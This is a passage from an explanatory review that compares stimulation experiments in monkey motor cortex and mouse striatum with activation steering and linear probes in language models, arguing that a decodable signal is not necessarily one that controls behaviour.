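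### Measuring the displacement

The researchers kept the light source in place at each site and moved a few electrodes around it over many sessions, recording 205 to 246 neurons per site. They defined the displacement as the average population state on stimulated trials minus the average state at the same moment on matching trials without light. The length of this difference tends to be too large, because two noisy averages differ even when the light has no effect. They therefore estimated the difference twice, from separate trials, and took the dot product of the two estimates, so that unrelated noise cancels on average.

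The displacement was larger than the distance between any two states that the population visited on normal trials, even states from different reach directions or times.

A large displacement could still be irrelevant to reaching if it lay entirely along directions in which activity never varies during the task. O'Shea and colleagues tested for this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. At each site, 16 to 18 dimensions captured 95 percent of the reliable variation on normal trials, and they call the space these dimensions span the task activity space. A displacement in a random direction among N neurons has about √(K/N) of its length within a given set of K dimensions, which is 30 percent for 18 dimensions and 205 neurons. The displacement caused by the light had a larger component in the task activity space than expected by chance.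 The light therefore moved activity partly along directions in which it normally varies during the task, but the reaches stayed the same.

### Electrical stimulation in the same areas

In two other monkeys, the researchers passed 20 to 160 microamperes through an electrode in M1 or PMd, usually for 200 milliseconds, and recorded nearby neurons with a dense probe. Current in PMd at the go cue delayed reaches by about 7 milliseconds, similar to the effect of light. But current during the reach, mainly in M1, visibly deflected the hand in some sessions.

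A statistical model helped to explain the difference. It describes firing rates without stimulation (x) and with stimulation (y) as

x = Cz + d

y = Cz̃ + Δ + d

where d is the neurons' baseline rates, z is a small set of variables that follow the course of the reach, and C converts them into firing rates. The term Δ is a push that is identical for every reach direction and every time of stimulation. If stimulation only adds activity, then z̃ equals z. This was true for light, since requiring the two to be equal did not make the model fit significantly worse. With current, it made the fit worse in many sessions.

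In those sessions, the current drew the states for different reaches closer together. O'Shea and colleagues measured this with a contraction factor β, where β² is the variance across reaches with stimulation divided by the variance without it. If two reaches have states at −3 and 3 along some axis, adding 10 to both leaves them 6 apart, while a contraction with β = 0.5 leaves them 3 apart. One possible cause is that artificial spikes traveling backward along axons collide with natural spikes and replace part of the normal signal.

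The contraction predicted how much the current changed the hand's velocity in M1, but the length of the displacement did not:

| Predictor of the change in hand velocity | Area | Variance explained (R²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | M1 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| Contraction | PMd | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Length of displacement | M1 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

In M1, the correlation between β and the velocity change was about −0.8. The velocity changes, averaged from 50 to 300 milliseconds after stimulation began, were at most a few tens of millimeters per second. In an example session, the peak speed of the reaches was 268 millimeters per second.

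The M1 result rests on 12 sessions, one of which used light. The current also varied between sessions, and a stronger current could have contracted the neural states and, separately, moved the arm by exciting output fibers. Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* that currents of 20 to 200 microamperes, applied to similar parts of motor cortex, typically made shoulder and upper-arm muscles contract. If current strength explained everything, we might expect the length of the displacement to predict the velocity change too, but a probe a few millimeters from the electrode may not have captured what happened at the electrode's tip.

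Light and current are also hard to compare because the two experiments used different monkeys and equipment. The monkeys that received light reached freely, with average peak speeds of 751 to 886 millimeters per second, while those that received current moved a handle.

### Three accounts of motor cortex

O'Shea and colleagues used these results to choose between three accounts of what determines activity during a reach:

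| Account | What determines activity | Expected response to a push |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional reservoir | Local connections that can sustain many different patterns | Complex, long-lasting changes after almost any push |
| Low-dimensional dynamics | The current state along a small number of dimensions | Lasting changes only if the push enters those dimensions |
| Externally set path | Input from elsewhere, such as the thalamus or sensory feedback | A quick return to the path after any push |

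The displacement decayed rapidly once the light went off, which is evidence against the reservoir model. In a simulated reservoir of 800 neurons, randomly perturbing the excitatory cells produced long-lasting responses that looked quite different from the monkeys' activity.

This may apply only to simple, well-practiced reaches. When monkeys tracked a changing force, Amematsro and colleagues found that M1 activity had many more dimensions than researchers had assumed, and moved between them as the task required. Both findings could be right if motor cortex has many sets of dimensions but uses only a few at a time. O'Shea and colleagues suggest that different tasks may use separate low-dimensional spaces.

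Activity following an externally set path would also return quickly after the light, so the evidence against that account comes from the electrical current. The contraction lasted for hundreds of milliseconds after the current stopped. The researchers predicted its later course with a network fitted only to normal trials, starting it from the part of the displacement that differed between reaches at the end of stimulation. In most sessions, the prediction correlated strongly with the activity over the next 200 milliseconds. The network also did better than networks with the same time constants but scrambled dynamics.

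However, the current might have changed the external path. O'Shea and colleagues mention that the current may have excited fibers arriving from the thalamus. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) cites perturbation experiments suggesting that thalamic input drives motor cortex activity during skilled movements. O'Shea and colleagues accept that the dynamics they measured probably reflect the loop between cortex and thalamus. Their results therefore support the claim that a few dimensions govern the activity more strongly than the claim that motor cortex generates it alone.

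### High variance without lasting influence

The low-dimensional account does not easily explain how quickly part of the displacement faded. If the dimensions where activity varies most also govern its future, the displacement the light caused along those dimensions should have faded slowly. A linear model fitted to normal trials predicted this, but the actual displacement vanished much faster. O'Shea and colleagues conclude that the task activity space is different from the task dynamics space, which they define as the dimensions whose current state determines how task-related activity will develop.

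They explain the difference with a network of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units. Its task dynamics space has one hundredth as many dimensions as the network has units, and activity outside this space cannot affect activity inside it. They fitted the network to normal trials only, then excited random groups of excitatory units. The simulated activity moved a long way along the high-variance dimensions and then quickly returned, as it had in the monkeys.

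Three variables are enough to illustrate the mechanism. Let e and i be the activity of excitatory and inhibitory cells, and let z be a slow variable that carries the plan for the reach. At each time step,

z → 0.95z

e → 5(e − i) + 3z

i → 5(e − i) + 3z

On normal trials, e and i rise and fall together as z drives them, and they account for about 95 percent of the variance. The table shows what a unit push on e or z adds to each of the three variables.

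| Steps after the push | Push on e: change in (e, i, z) | Push on z: change in (e, i, z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 | (5, 5, 0) | (3, 3, 0.95) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (2.85, 2.85, 0.90) |
| 10 | (0, 0, 0) | (1.89, 1.89, 0.60) |

The perturbation of e first grows fivefold because nothing balances the extra excitation, then disappears once inhibition rises to balance it. This is another case of non-normal amplification, but unlike in ALM, the amplified activity has no later effect. A principal component analysis of normal trials would mainly identify e and i, although only z affects what happens later.

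A random push is unlikely to point along the few dimensions that correspond to z. In the large network, about √(1/100), or a tenth, of the push's length lies in the task dynamics space.

The network's success is impressive because the researchers fit its connections without using any stimulated trials. But they designed it after learning that the light had no effect on reaches, and they built in the rule that outside activity cannot enter the task dynamics space. The simulations therefore show that such a rule can explain the data, but they don't show that the cortex follows it.

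*BAND*, an analysis of motor cortex during reaching, provides some independent support for the idea that small signals matter. Relatively small patterns of activity carried considerable information about how the movements varied. But when a force disturbed the reach, the movement changed before this activity did, so the activity encoding the corrections was at least partly a response to feedback.

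### Other explanations for the unchanged reaches

The light excited whichever neurons were nearby and sensitive enough, and was not aimed at a decoder axis. At the M1 site, a single pattern accounted for about 95 percent of the added activity, so the experiment tested roughly one arbitrary direction in neural activity space per site. That direction was the same for every reach, whereas a decoder of reach direction depends on the differences between reaches. The added activity could therefore overlap with the task activity space and still miss the axes such a decoder would use.

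The result is more informative about a decoder of movement onset. Just before a reach, motor cortex produces a large signal that is similar for all reach directions, and some researchers have proposed that this signal triggers the movement. O'Shea and colleagues note that the light evoked a similar pattern without triggering a movement. This is the closest their experiment comes to identifying a decodable direction that does not drive movement, although the two patterns may not be identical.

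The model explains why the displacement faded so quickly, but not why the arm was unaffected while it lasted. In the monkeys, the displacement lasted as long as the light did, and some of the pulses came during the reach. Either the pathways from motor cortex to the muscles must not have transmitted the added pattern, or something downstream must have canceled it. O'Shea and colleagues fitted their network to neural activity and not to arm movements, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

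It is unlikely that the light pushed the arm off course and the monkeys then corrected it. In *Rapid Online Corrections for Proprioceptive and Visual Perturbations Recruit Similar Circuits*, monkeys began correcting a disturbed reach in under 200 milliseconds, but the reaches still took 24 to 138 percent longer than undisturbed ones. A disturbance of that kind should have changed the hand's velocity, but the light had no measurable effect on it. Circuits in the spinal cord or elsewhere could still have canceled the extra signal before it reached the muscles.

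When the light came before the reach, the cortex may have corrected the displacement, as *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* predicts for pushes that would alter the coming movement. In that case, the light did disturb an important direction. The slower reactions after light at the go cue would fit this explanation if the monkeys needed a little longer to finish preparing. Correction can't explain why light during the reach had no effect, because the displacement was still present while the hand was moving.

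The effect of a perturbation on preparation also depends on the task. In *Continuous sensorimotor transformation enhances robustness of neural dynamics to perturbation*, Zheng, Wang and Cui (2025) found that current in motor cortex slowed monkeys' reactions to a stationary target, but not to a moving one they had to intercept.

Stronger light can move the arm. In *Forelimb movements evoked by optogenetic stimulation of the macaque motor cortex*, Watanabe, Sano and colleagues (2020) evoked finger, forearm or shoulder movements in all five monkeys, comparable to those evoked by electrical current. They used a virus that produced high levels of a different opsin, and light of 229 to 1,910 milliwatts per square millimeter, compared with 95 in the reaching experiment. At 55 percent of the sites where the light excited neurons, the spikes became stunted, probably because the stimulation had driven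 the cells close to their limit.

O'Shea and colleagues argue that very strong light should contract neural states, because neurons near their maximum rate can no longer respond differently to different reaches. Watanabe and colleagues report results compatible with this, but did not measure whether neural states contracted. The unchanged reaches are therefore evidence about one pattern and strength of stimulation, not about optogenetic excitation of motor cortex in general.

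### What an aimed push would add

In a 2022 conference abstract, O'Shea and colleagues hypothesize that a purely additive push could strongly affect behavior if experimenters aimed it at the dimensions that govern the dynamics. Such an experiment would be a much better test than comparing light with current, because the same method could produce both the effective push and the control. In their network, a push entirely within the task dynamics space would need to be only a tenth as long as a random one to displace activity in that space by the same amount.

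Experimenters could estimate the task dynamics space from normal trials and then, during a reach to one target, push activity within that space toward the state for a second target. The hand should veer toward the second target. An equally large push along high-variance dimensions outside the space should have little effect. If the push within the space failed to redirect the hand, even though recordings confirmed that the displacement had persisted, that would be evidence against the account.

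Such a push would have to raise the activity of some neurons and lower that of others, in proportions that a model specifies. *A Framework for Closed-Loop All-Optical Control of Cortex-Wide Neural Dynamics* describes a way to compute stimulation patterns that steer activity along a chosen path, provided the path lies within a subspace that stimulation can control. Its preliminary experiments have controlled single brain areas in closed loop, but have not yet steered activity along paths through several dimensions.

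## Push and pull in the mouse striatum: neurons chosen by decoder weight

Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, used the weights of a decoder to choose which neurons to stimulate in the dorsolateral striatum of mice. In the reaching experiment, by contrast, the light excited whichever neurons were near it. The striatum is a major input structure of the basal ganglia, which help animals select actions and learn from rewards.

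The cortex sends the striatum signals about specific movement plans, but the striatum connects only indirectly to the spinal cord. Researchers have traditionally thought that the striatum controls how vigorously an animal moves and which movements it learns to repeat, while other areas work out the details. Parkinson's disease, which deprives the striatum of dopamine, makes movements weaker and harder to start. If the striatum only sets vigor, a decoder might still distinguish two actions from striatal activity, but pushing that activity along the decoder axis should not affect one action more than the other.

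### Two actions with nearly the same muscles

The mice rested their right paw on a fixed joystick and pushed or pulled it without a cue, while sensors measured the force. Pushes and pulls that were strong and long enough earned a drop of sugar water. In the stimulation experiments, an action stopped earning rewards when it made up more than 70 percent of the last ten actions, so the mice had a reason to keep doing both.

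Recordings from four forelimb muscles showed that mice tensed opposing muscles together both when pushing and when pulling, but to different extents. The activity common to the two actions varied more than the difference between them. This similarity makes the test demanding, because a signal that simply energized the forelimb would strengthen both actions.

The researchers imaged up to about 200 striatal neurons at once through a thin lens implanted in the brain. A linear decoder could distinguish pushes from pulls well above chance from the first training session. It could still do so when the researchers compared only pushes and pulls with similar force, duration and licking. The decoder worked no worse when only one of the actions earned a reward. It also worked in mutant mice that lacked a receptor needed for normal learning in the striatum and never learned which action earned the reward.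 The decoder was therefore not just detecting an expectation of reward.

### From decoder weights to laser targets

Each stimulation session began with a calibration block, in which the mouse pushed and pulled without stimulation. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues then fitted a linear support vector machine to the neurons' activity around the moment of peak force. This decoder separates two sets of population states by the widest possible margin. Neurons with positive weights favored "push" and those with negative weights favored "pull".

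The researchers formed a push ensemble and a pull ensemble of equal size from the neurons with the largest weights for each action. The ensembles had 4 to 11 neurons, with a mean of 6.7 over 21 sessions in 10 mice. To stimulate as many neurons as possible, the researchers set the ensemble size to the number of candidates for whichever action had fewer. The ensemble for that action therefore included all its candidates, even any with small weights.

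The laser came on about 2 milliseconds after the force crossed 3 grams and stimulated the ensemble for 100 milliseconds. Each push or pull could trigger stimulation of the push ensemble, the pull ensemble or neither, which gave six interleaved conditions.

This procedure follows the decoder more closely than the holographic experiments in sensory cortex, but the light still does not push activity exactly along the decoder axis. Suppose the decoder uses 14 neurons with weights of equal size, 7 positive and 7 negative. Exciting the 7 push neurons equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the decoder axis, an angle of 45 degrees. We can split this excitation into two parts:

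(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

In each pair of numbers, the first is the change in every push neuron and the second is the change in every pull neuron. Exciting the push ensemble, (1, 0), is the sum of half of (1, 1), which raises all the activity without changing the decoder's output, and half of (1, −1), which lies along the decoder axis. Exciting the pull ensemble, (0, 1), produces the same general increase but moves activity the opposite way along the axis. Comparing the two ensembles therefore isolates the effect of the decoder axis better than comparing either one with no stimulation.

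The experiment does not distinguish the decoder axis from the coding direction. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues confirmed that the push ensemble was more active during pushes and the pull ensemble during pulls, so the neurons chosen by decoder weight also had matching selectivity. Choosing neurons by the difference in their average activity between pushes and pulls might have produced similar ensembles.

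The timing also doesn't match exactly, because the decoder describes activity at peak force and the light came on earlier, as the force was building. Before an action began, the axes that best separated pushes from pulls differed from the peak-force axis, but they turned toward it as the peak approached.

### Checking the projection afterward

To find out whether stimulation had moved activity the right way, the researchers computed the projection onto the decoder axis,

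p = w · x

where x is the population state and w is the list of decoder weights, scaled to length 1. The projection rose after they stimulated the push ensemble and fell after they stimulated the pull ensemble. The stimulated ensemble also became more active than the other ensemble and the neurons they had not targeted.

This check is useful but partly guaranteed to succeed. If the light raises the activity of each stimulated neuron by δ, p changes by δ times the sum of their weights, even if no other neuron responds. The result confirms that the intended neurons responded and that the rest of the recorded network did not cancel their effect on the projection, but it does not show that the wider population moved toward its natural state for a push or a pull. In visual cortex, Marshel and colleagues had left every stimulated neuron out of their decoder for this reason.

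Recording in other areas can also show whether an imposed signal spreads. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, experimenters stimulated similarly tuned neurons in V1 while recording from surrounding areas. Like Marshel and colleagues, they used a decoder trained only on responses to real stimuli. An equivalent experiment in the striatum would test whether stimulating the push ensemble makes activity in motor cortex or the brainstem more like activity during a natural push.

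### Force increased only for the matching action

Stimulating the push ensemble during a push made mice push harder at the end of the 100-millisecond stimulation, and stimulating the pull ensemble during a pull made them pull harder. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues call these pairings congruent. Non-congruent stimulation, such as exciting the pull ensemble during a push, did not change the force significantly. The difference between congruent and non-congruent stimulation was itself significant, which is stronger evidence than a significant effect in only one condition.

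| Stimulated cell type | Sessions | Mice | Data points | Congruent stimulation | Non-congruent stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 neurons | 12 | 9 | 24 | Force increased | No significant change |
| D2 neurons | 9 | 5 | 18 | Force increased | No significant change |

The main text does not give the increase in grams. A conference abstract on the same task, *Optical interrogation of striatal ensembles during a minimal motor task* (Peterka, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues, 2024), described the changes in the mice's actions as small but perceptible. Vaz has deposited the raw data in *Holographic stimulation of neuronal ensembles in striatum*, so other researchers can estimate the size of the effect.

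The samples are small, and the data points are not fully independent because each session contributed two. The experiment used only ten mice, so at least four must have contributed to both the D1 and the D2 results. The D2 result therefore does not replicate the D1 result in a separate group of animals.

A small change in force is hard to measure when the force is already rising quickly, because a misalignment of a few milliseconds between two trials could create a false difference. The researchers therefore matched stimulated and unstimulated trials by the force at the start of stimulation and the average force over the preceding 100 milliseconds. Any remaining timing error should have affected congruent and non-congruent trials about equally, so it would not easily explain the difference between them.

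Another abstract by Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues has the same title, and the abstract of *Striatal ensembles specify and control ongoing actions at fine motor resolution*, by Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues, has almost the same wording. Both say that stimulation "biased ongoing force", whereas the December 2025 abstract says that it increased the force. In all versions, the effect depended on a match between the ensemble and the action.

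### D1 and D2 neurons had similar effects

The striatum's output neurons fall into two main classes, D1 and D2, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. Exciting a D2 ensemble strengthened the matching action. We would expect the opposite from the classical account, in which D1 neurons promote movement through the direct pathway and D2 neurons suppress it through the indirect pathway. The decoder could also tell pushes from pulls equally well using either class.

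Earlier results on D2 neurons are mixed and vary with the part of the striatum. In *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions*, stimulating D2 neurons in bulk with light slowed mice down in the dorsomedial striatum. It had no significant effect in the dorsolateral striatum (p = 0.32, five mice), the area that Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues studied. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* (2025) reports that inhibiting neurons of the two pathways in the dorsomedial striatum had opposite effects on frontal cortex.

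Bulk stimulation also excites neurons associated with many actions, and their combined effect may be a poor guide to what an ensemble active during only one action does. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues suggest that D2 neurons may influence movement through routes that bypass the classical suppressive pathway. They also found that force rose sooner after D1 stimulation than after D2 stimulation, so the two classes may have different roles.

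Alternatively, the D2 neurons may have had a suppressive effect. The joystick measures only net force, and the mice tensed opposing muscles during both actions. If stimulating the D2 push ensemble relaxed the muscles that work against a push, the mouse would push harder. Recording from the muscles during stimulation could test this.

### Does the comparison rule out general invigoration?

The non-congruent condition rules out an effect that is equally strong for every ensemble and every action. The most obvious alternative to specific control is that exciting a few striatal neurons makes the mouse put more force into whatever it is doing, but then exciting the push ensemble should have strengthened pulls too. The condition is a good control because it used the same mice, the same kind of light and the same number of neurons.

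The result does not fit a simple readout of the decoder axis either. If force depended only on activity along this axis, exciting the pull ensemble should have weakened a push about as much as exciting the push ensemble strengthened it.

To make this concrete, let g be the general boost that stimulating either ensemble gives to the ongoing action, and let k be the effect of moving activity along the decoder axis. The change in the strength of the ongoing action is then

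congruent: g + k

non-congruent: g − k

The significant difference between the conditions implies that k is greater than zero. But if non-congruent stimulation really has no effect, g must equal k, so general invigoration would account for half of the congruent effect. For example, if congruent stimulation produced an increase of 1 gram and non-congruent stimulation produced none, g and k would each be 0.5 grams.

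The equations assume that the two effects add, which may be wrong. Perhaps each ensemble strengthens only its own action and has no effect while the mouse is doing something else. This would produce the same pattern without a general boost. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest weakening from non-congruent stimulation, in which case g would be smaller than k.

Another possible explanation is that neurons already active during the current action respond more strongly to the laser. The light would then have activated the ensemble more strongly in the congruent condition. Comparing the same ensemble's response to the light during pushes and pulls would test this.

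The effect of bulk stimulation can also depend on the movement under way. Yttri and Dudman (2016), in *Opponent and bidirectional control of movement velocity in the basal ganglia*, stimulated the two pathways while mice were moving. As *Differential modulation of movement speed with state-dependent deep brain stimulation* summarizes such work, stimulating direct-pathway neurons during movement made fast movements faster and slow movements slower. An effect that depends on the ongoing action is therefore not enough to show that specific ensembles matter. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues have better evidence because they also changed the ensemble while the action stayed the same.

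Reinforcement is a less likely explanation, although striatal stimulation can reinforce behavior. In *Striatal modulation supports policy-specific reinforcement and not action selection*, mice stopped or turned left more often after brief stimulation had accompanied those behaviors. In the joystick experiment, however, the force changed within 100 milliseconds, and the researchers compared stimulated trials with unstimulated ones in the same block. If stimulation had gradually taught the mice to push harder, their unstimulated pushes should have become stronger too.

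A quick surge of dopamine is also an unlikely cause. In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, stimulating midbrain neurons raised striatal dopamine but did not make mice press a lever more vigorously, even though the stimulation was strong enough to reinforce their behavior.

### Ensembles that would isolate the decoder axis

Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues compared only push and pull ensembles. Stimulating other ensembles of the same size could show whether decoder weight itself matters. The table gives the expected change in force if the effect depended on only one property of the stimulated neurons.

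| Additional ensemble | If any neurons will do | If activity during the current action matters | If decoder weight matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight, inactive during both actions | Increase | No change | No change |
| Low weight, equally active during both actions | Increase | Increase | No change |
| Large weight favoring the current action, but equally active during both | Increase | Increase | Increase |
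| Large weight favoring the current action, but inactive during both | Increase | No change | Increase |

Exciting the low-weight ensemble that is active during both actions would be an especially informative test. Its neurons should be as active during a push as those in the push ensemble, and no less active during a pull than during a push. If exciting them strengthened pushes as much as exciting the push ensemble did, the decoder weights would have been useful only for finding active neurons.

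Neurons with a large weight but little selectivity are harder to find. They resemble neuron 2 in the two-neuron example, whose weight only canceled shared noise. Stimulating them would help distinguish the decoder axis from the coding direction.

A random ensemble would be easier to choose but less precise. The weights of only about seven neurons could by chance add up to a substantial push or pull signal, and the ensemble might share neurons with the action-specific ones. Experimenters would need many random ensembles, or one selected so that its weights cancel. They would also need more neurons that respond to the laser, since the original ensembles used nearly all the candidates on at least one side.

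The decoder axis could still matter in the striatum even if exciting a low-weight ensemble strongly affected behavior. The network fitted to frontal motor cortex suggests that weakly selective neurons can influence behavior by driving others. Experimenters would therefore have to check whether exciting the low-weight neurons also moved the rest of the population along the axis.

### Strengthening an action without choosing it

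Stimulation in this experiment began only after the mouse had produced 3 grams of force in one direction, when it had already chosen between pushing and pulling. The stimulation did not turn a push into a pull. The result therefore supports a role for these neurons in controlling the force of an ongoing action, but it does not show that they select the action or can start one.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted stimulation of motor cortex neural ensembles drives learned movements*, tested whether stimulating neurons in the primary motor cortex could start a movement. They used holographic light to excite functionally defined ensembles in mice that had learned to press a lever, and concluded that this stimulation drives learned movements. A similar test in the striatum would apply the light while the mouse holds the joystick at rest and measure whether it begins to push or pull.

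To test selection, experimenters would have to intervene before the mouse commits to an action. The striatum carries information about the coming push or pull more than half a second ahead, but along different axes and partly in different neurons than at peak force. Ensembles chosen from the peak-force decoder may therefore be the wrong targets. A decoder fitted to the preparatory activity could supply better ones, but because the mice act without a cue, the system would have to use the neural activity itself to predict when an action is coming.

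## Activation steering in language models: the same test in artificial networks

The light in the striatum experiment pushed activity only roughly along the decoder axis. Researchers who study language models can add any vector to a model's internal activity, so they can push exactly along the decoder axis, the coding direction or any direction in between, and compare how each push changes the model's output.

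### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Each token passes through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers called the hidden state, h. Each layer adds its output to this list, so researchers also call the running total the residual stream, a name unrelated to the residual dimensions of motor cortex. Attention heads, which are part of each layer, bring in information from earlier tokens.

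A linear probe is a linear decoder for hidden states, whose output w · h might indicate whether a statement is true. Activation steering replaces h with

h + a·v

while the model is running, where v is the steering vector and a sets the strength of the push. The usual choice for v is the average hidden state for one set of texts minus the average for a contrasting set.

| Language model | Counterpart in the brain experiments |
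|---|---|
| Hidden state at one layer and token | Population state |
| Weights of a linear probe | Decoder axis |
| Difference between two average hidden states | Coding direction |
| Adding a steering vector | Microstimulation or holographic stimulation |
| Ablation, or switching off part of the network | Silencing |
| The way later layers use the hidden state | Readout |

Researchers in both fields have drawn this parallel, mostly to borrow methods and avoid old mistakes. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that neuroscientists' experience with a complex neural system can help people trying to understand artificial ones. They trace representation engineering, a family of methods that includes steering, to a view in neuroscience that the states of whole neural populations explain cognition.

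*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes principles for drawing conclusions from experiments on networks. One is to distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. They note that visual categories can be decoded from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorize what they see. Similarly, language models encode grammatical properties of text that they don't need for the task they were trained on. To test whether a network uses the information, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing it and checking whether later computations change as expected.

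### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering. They built a continuous family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ and Σ are the mean difference and the within-class covariance, as in the linear discriminant, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction takes full account of how the hidden-state values vary together. When λ is very large, it is simply the mean difference. In the earlier two-neuron example, w_λ is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8). Raising λ from 0 to 1 to 10 reduces the angle from the coding direction from 39 to 22 to 4 degrees, and the decoder's accuracy falls from 95 to 92 to 86 percent.

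A strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so comparing directions at equal strength could favor whichever one disrupts the model most. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared the directions at strengths that changed these predictions by the same amount, which they call a fixed side effect.

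The experiments covered two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model favored a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive versus negative words after a review.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probes worked best when λ was about equal to the average within-class variance per dimension. At that value, a probe ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent when the mean difference was used as the probe. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times as large, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference.

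| Steering effect, relative to the mean difference | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 21–64% as strong | 99–111% as strong |
| Best direction in the family | At most 9.6% stronger | 27–56% stronger |

The best truthfulness probe was therefore a poor steering vector, while the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference. The advantage of an intermediate direction for sentiment was less stable. The main experiment used different texts for probing and steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The advantage also depended on the layer and on whether they added the vector to the hidden state or rotated the hidden state toward it.

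The order of the two optima was much more consistent. Across ten layers in each model, the best steering direction either matched the best probe or lay further toward the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Ties also count, so the gap was not necessarily wide in every case.

Sadeghi and Becker could predict where steering would work best by assuming that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects behavior. In the formula v · s, this means the readout points along the coding direction. This result fits Haufe's distinction between a filter and a pattern, since some of the probe's weights only cancel unrelated variation. No brain experiment described so far could separate the two axes in this way.

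Sadeghi and Becker also found this difference between probing and steering when they transferred directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted to neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of their steering effect, less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, and the maps may account for some of the loss.

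### Readable signals that did not control behavior

Some signals in language models resemble those in LIP, which predicted monkeys' choices although silencing the area had little effect on their sensitivity to motion. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) looked for a signal that could be used to prevent medical errors. Llama-3.1-8B answered each exam question ten times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. Liu classified an error as "overthinking" if the model got that question right at least 60 percent of the time. Since the model could usually answer these questions, a small push toward the hidden states of correct answers might have been enough to fix the errors.

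A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7 percent from always guessing "other". With both kinds of error weighted equally, its accuracy was 62.3 percent. A different probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5 percent accuracy.

Liu tried 29 combinations of steering vector, layer and strength on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved the model's accuracy. Vectors tailored to each kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering along the direction from errors in general toward correct answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

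The same method could change how often the model refused requests, so the steering code did work. Pushing along the vectors also changed between 38 and 56 percent of the medical answers in three conditions that Liu examined in detail, but it did not make the answers more accurate.

Liu also removed the overthinking direction from the hidden state altogether, a much more precise intervention than silencing a brain area. This lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu attributes the drop to the error signal sharing its direction with activity the model needs to answer the question. A small network trained to edit the hidden states nonlinearly did raise accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. This suggests that using a single fixed vector was part of the problem, although the gain is small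 for a study with so many comparisons.

Timing may matter too. Liu's main probe used the hidden state at the end of the answer. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, was right only 54.4 percent of the time, where chance was 50. Vectors taken from that point didn't help either. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the best steering vectors come from hidden states just before a model produces the target behavior. The best axes in the mouse striatum also changed between preparation and peak force.

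Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a simpler signal. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after the same loss has been settled, a pattern economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma 3 4B scenarios that differed in whether the outcome was settled, and asked it for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5.

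The direction was the mean difference in layer 18 activations between settled and paper outcomes, computed from 756 pairs of prompts. In new pairs, the settled version lay farther along this direction 91.1 percent of the time. The figure was 80.6 percent for prompts that asked about wagers or investments.

Steering along the direction had no consistent effect on these choices. The median changes in wager and risk rating, compared with unsteered answers to the same prompts, were zero at all five strengths tested. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs under steering toward "settled", but it also rose by 12 francs under steering in the opposite direction. If the direction controlled risk-taking, reversing the steering should have reversed the effect.

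The control experiment was less reassuring than Liu's. Walsh and Barkett asked the model to say whether each outcome was settled, an answer that should depend directly on the signal. Pushing toward "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0 to 19.8 percent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 12.0 percent. Both changes were in the expected direction but small. The model was also barely better than chance at this task even without steering, and some prompts contained the instruction twice. It is therefore hard to tell whether the model ignores the signal when choosing a wager or whether this kind of push was ineffective. The study pushed only the last token, at only one layer.

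A third case is a model small enough to search thoroughly. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter network to combine six numbers into a target number, going back a step when it reached a dead end. Probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end of the reasoning they ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 94 percent of the time.

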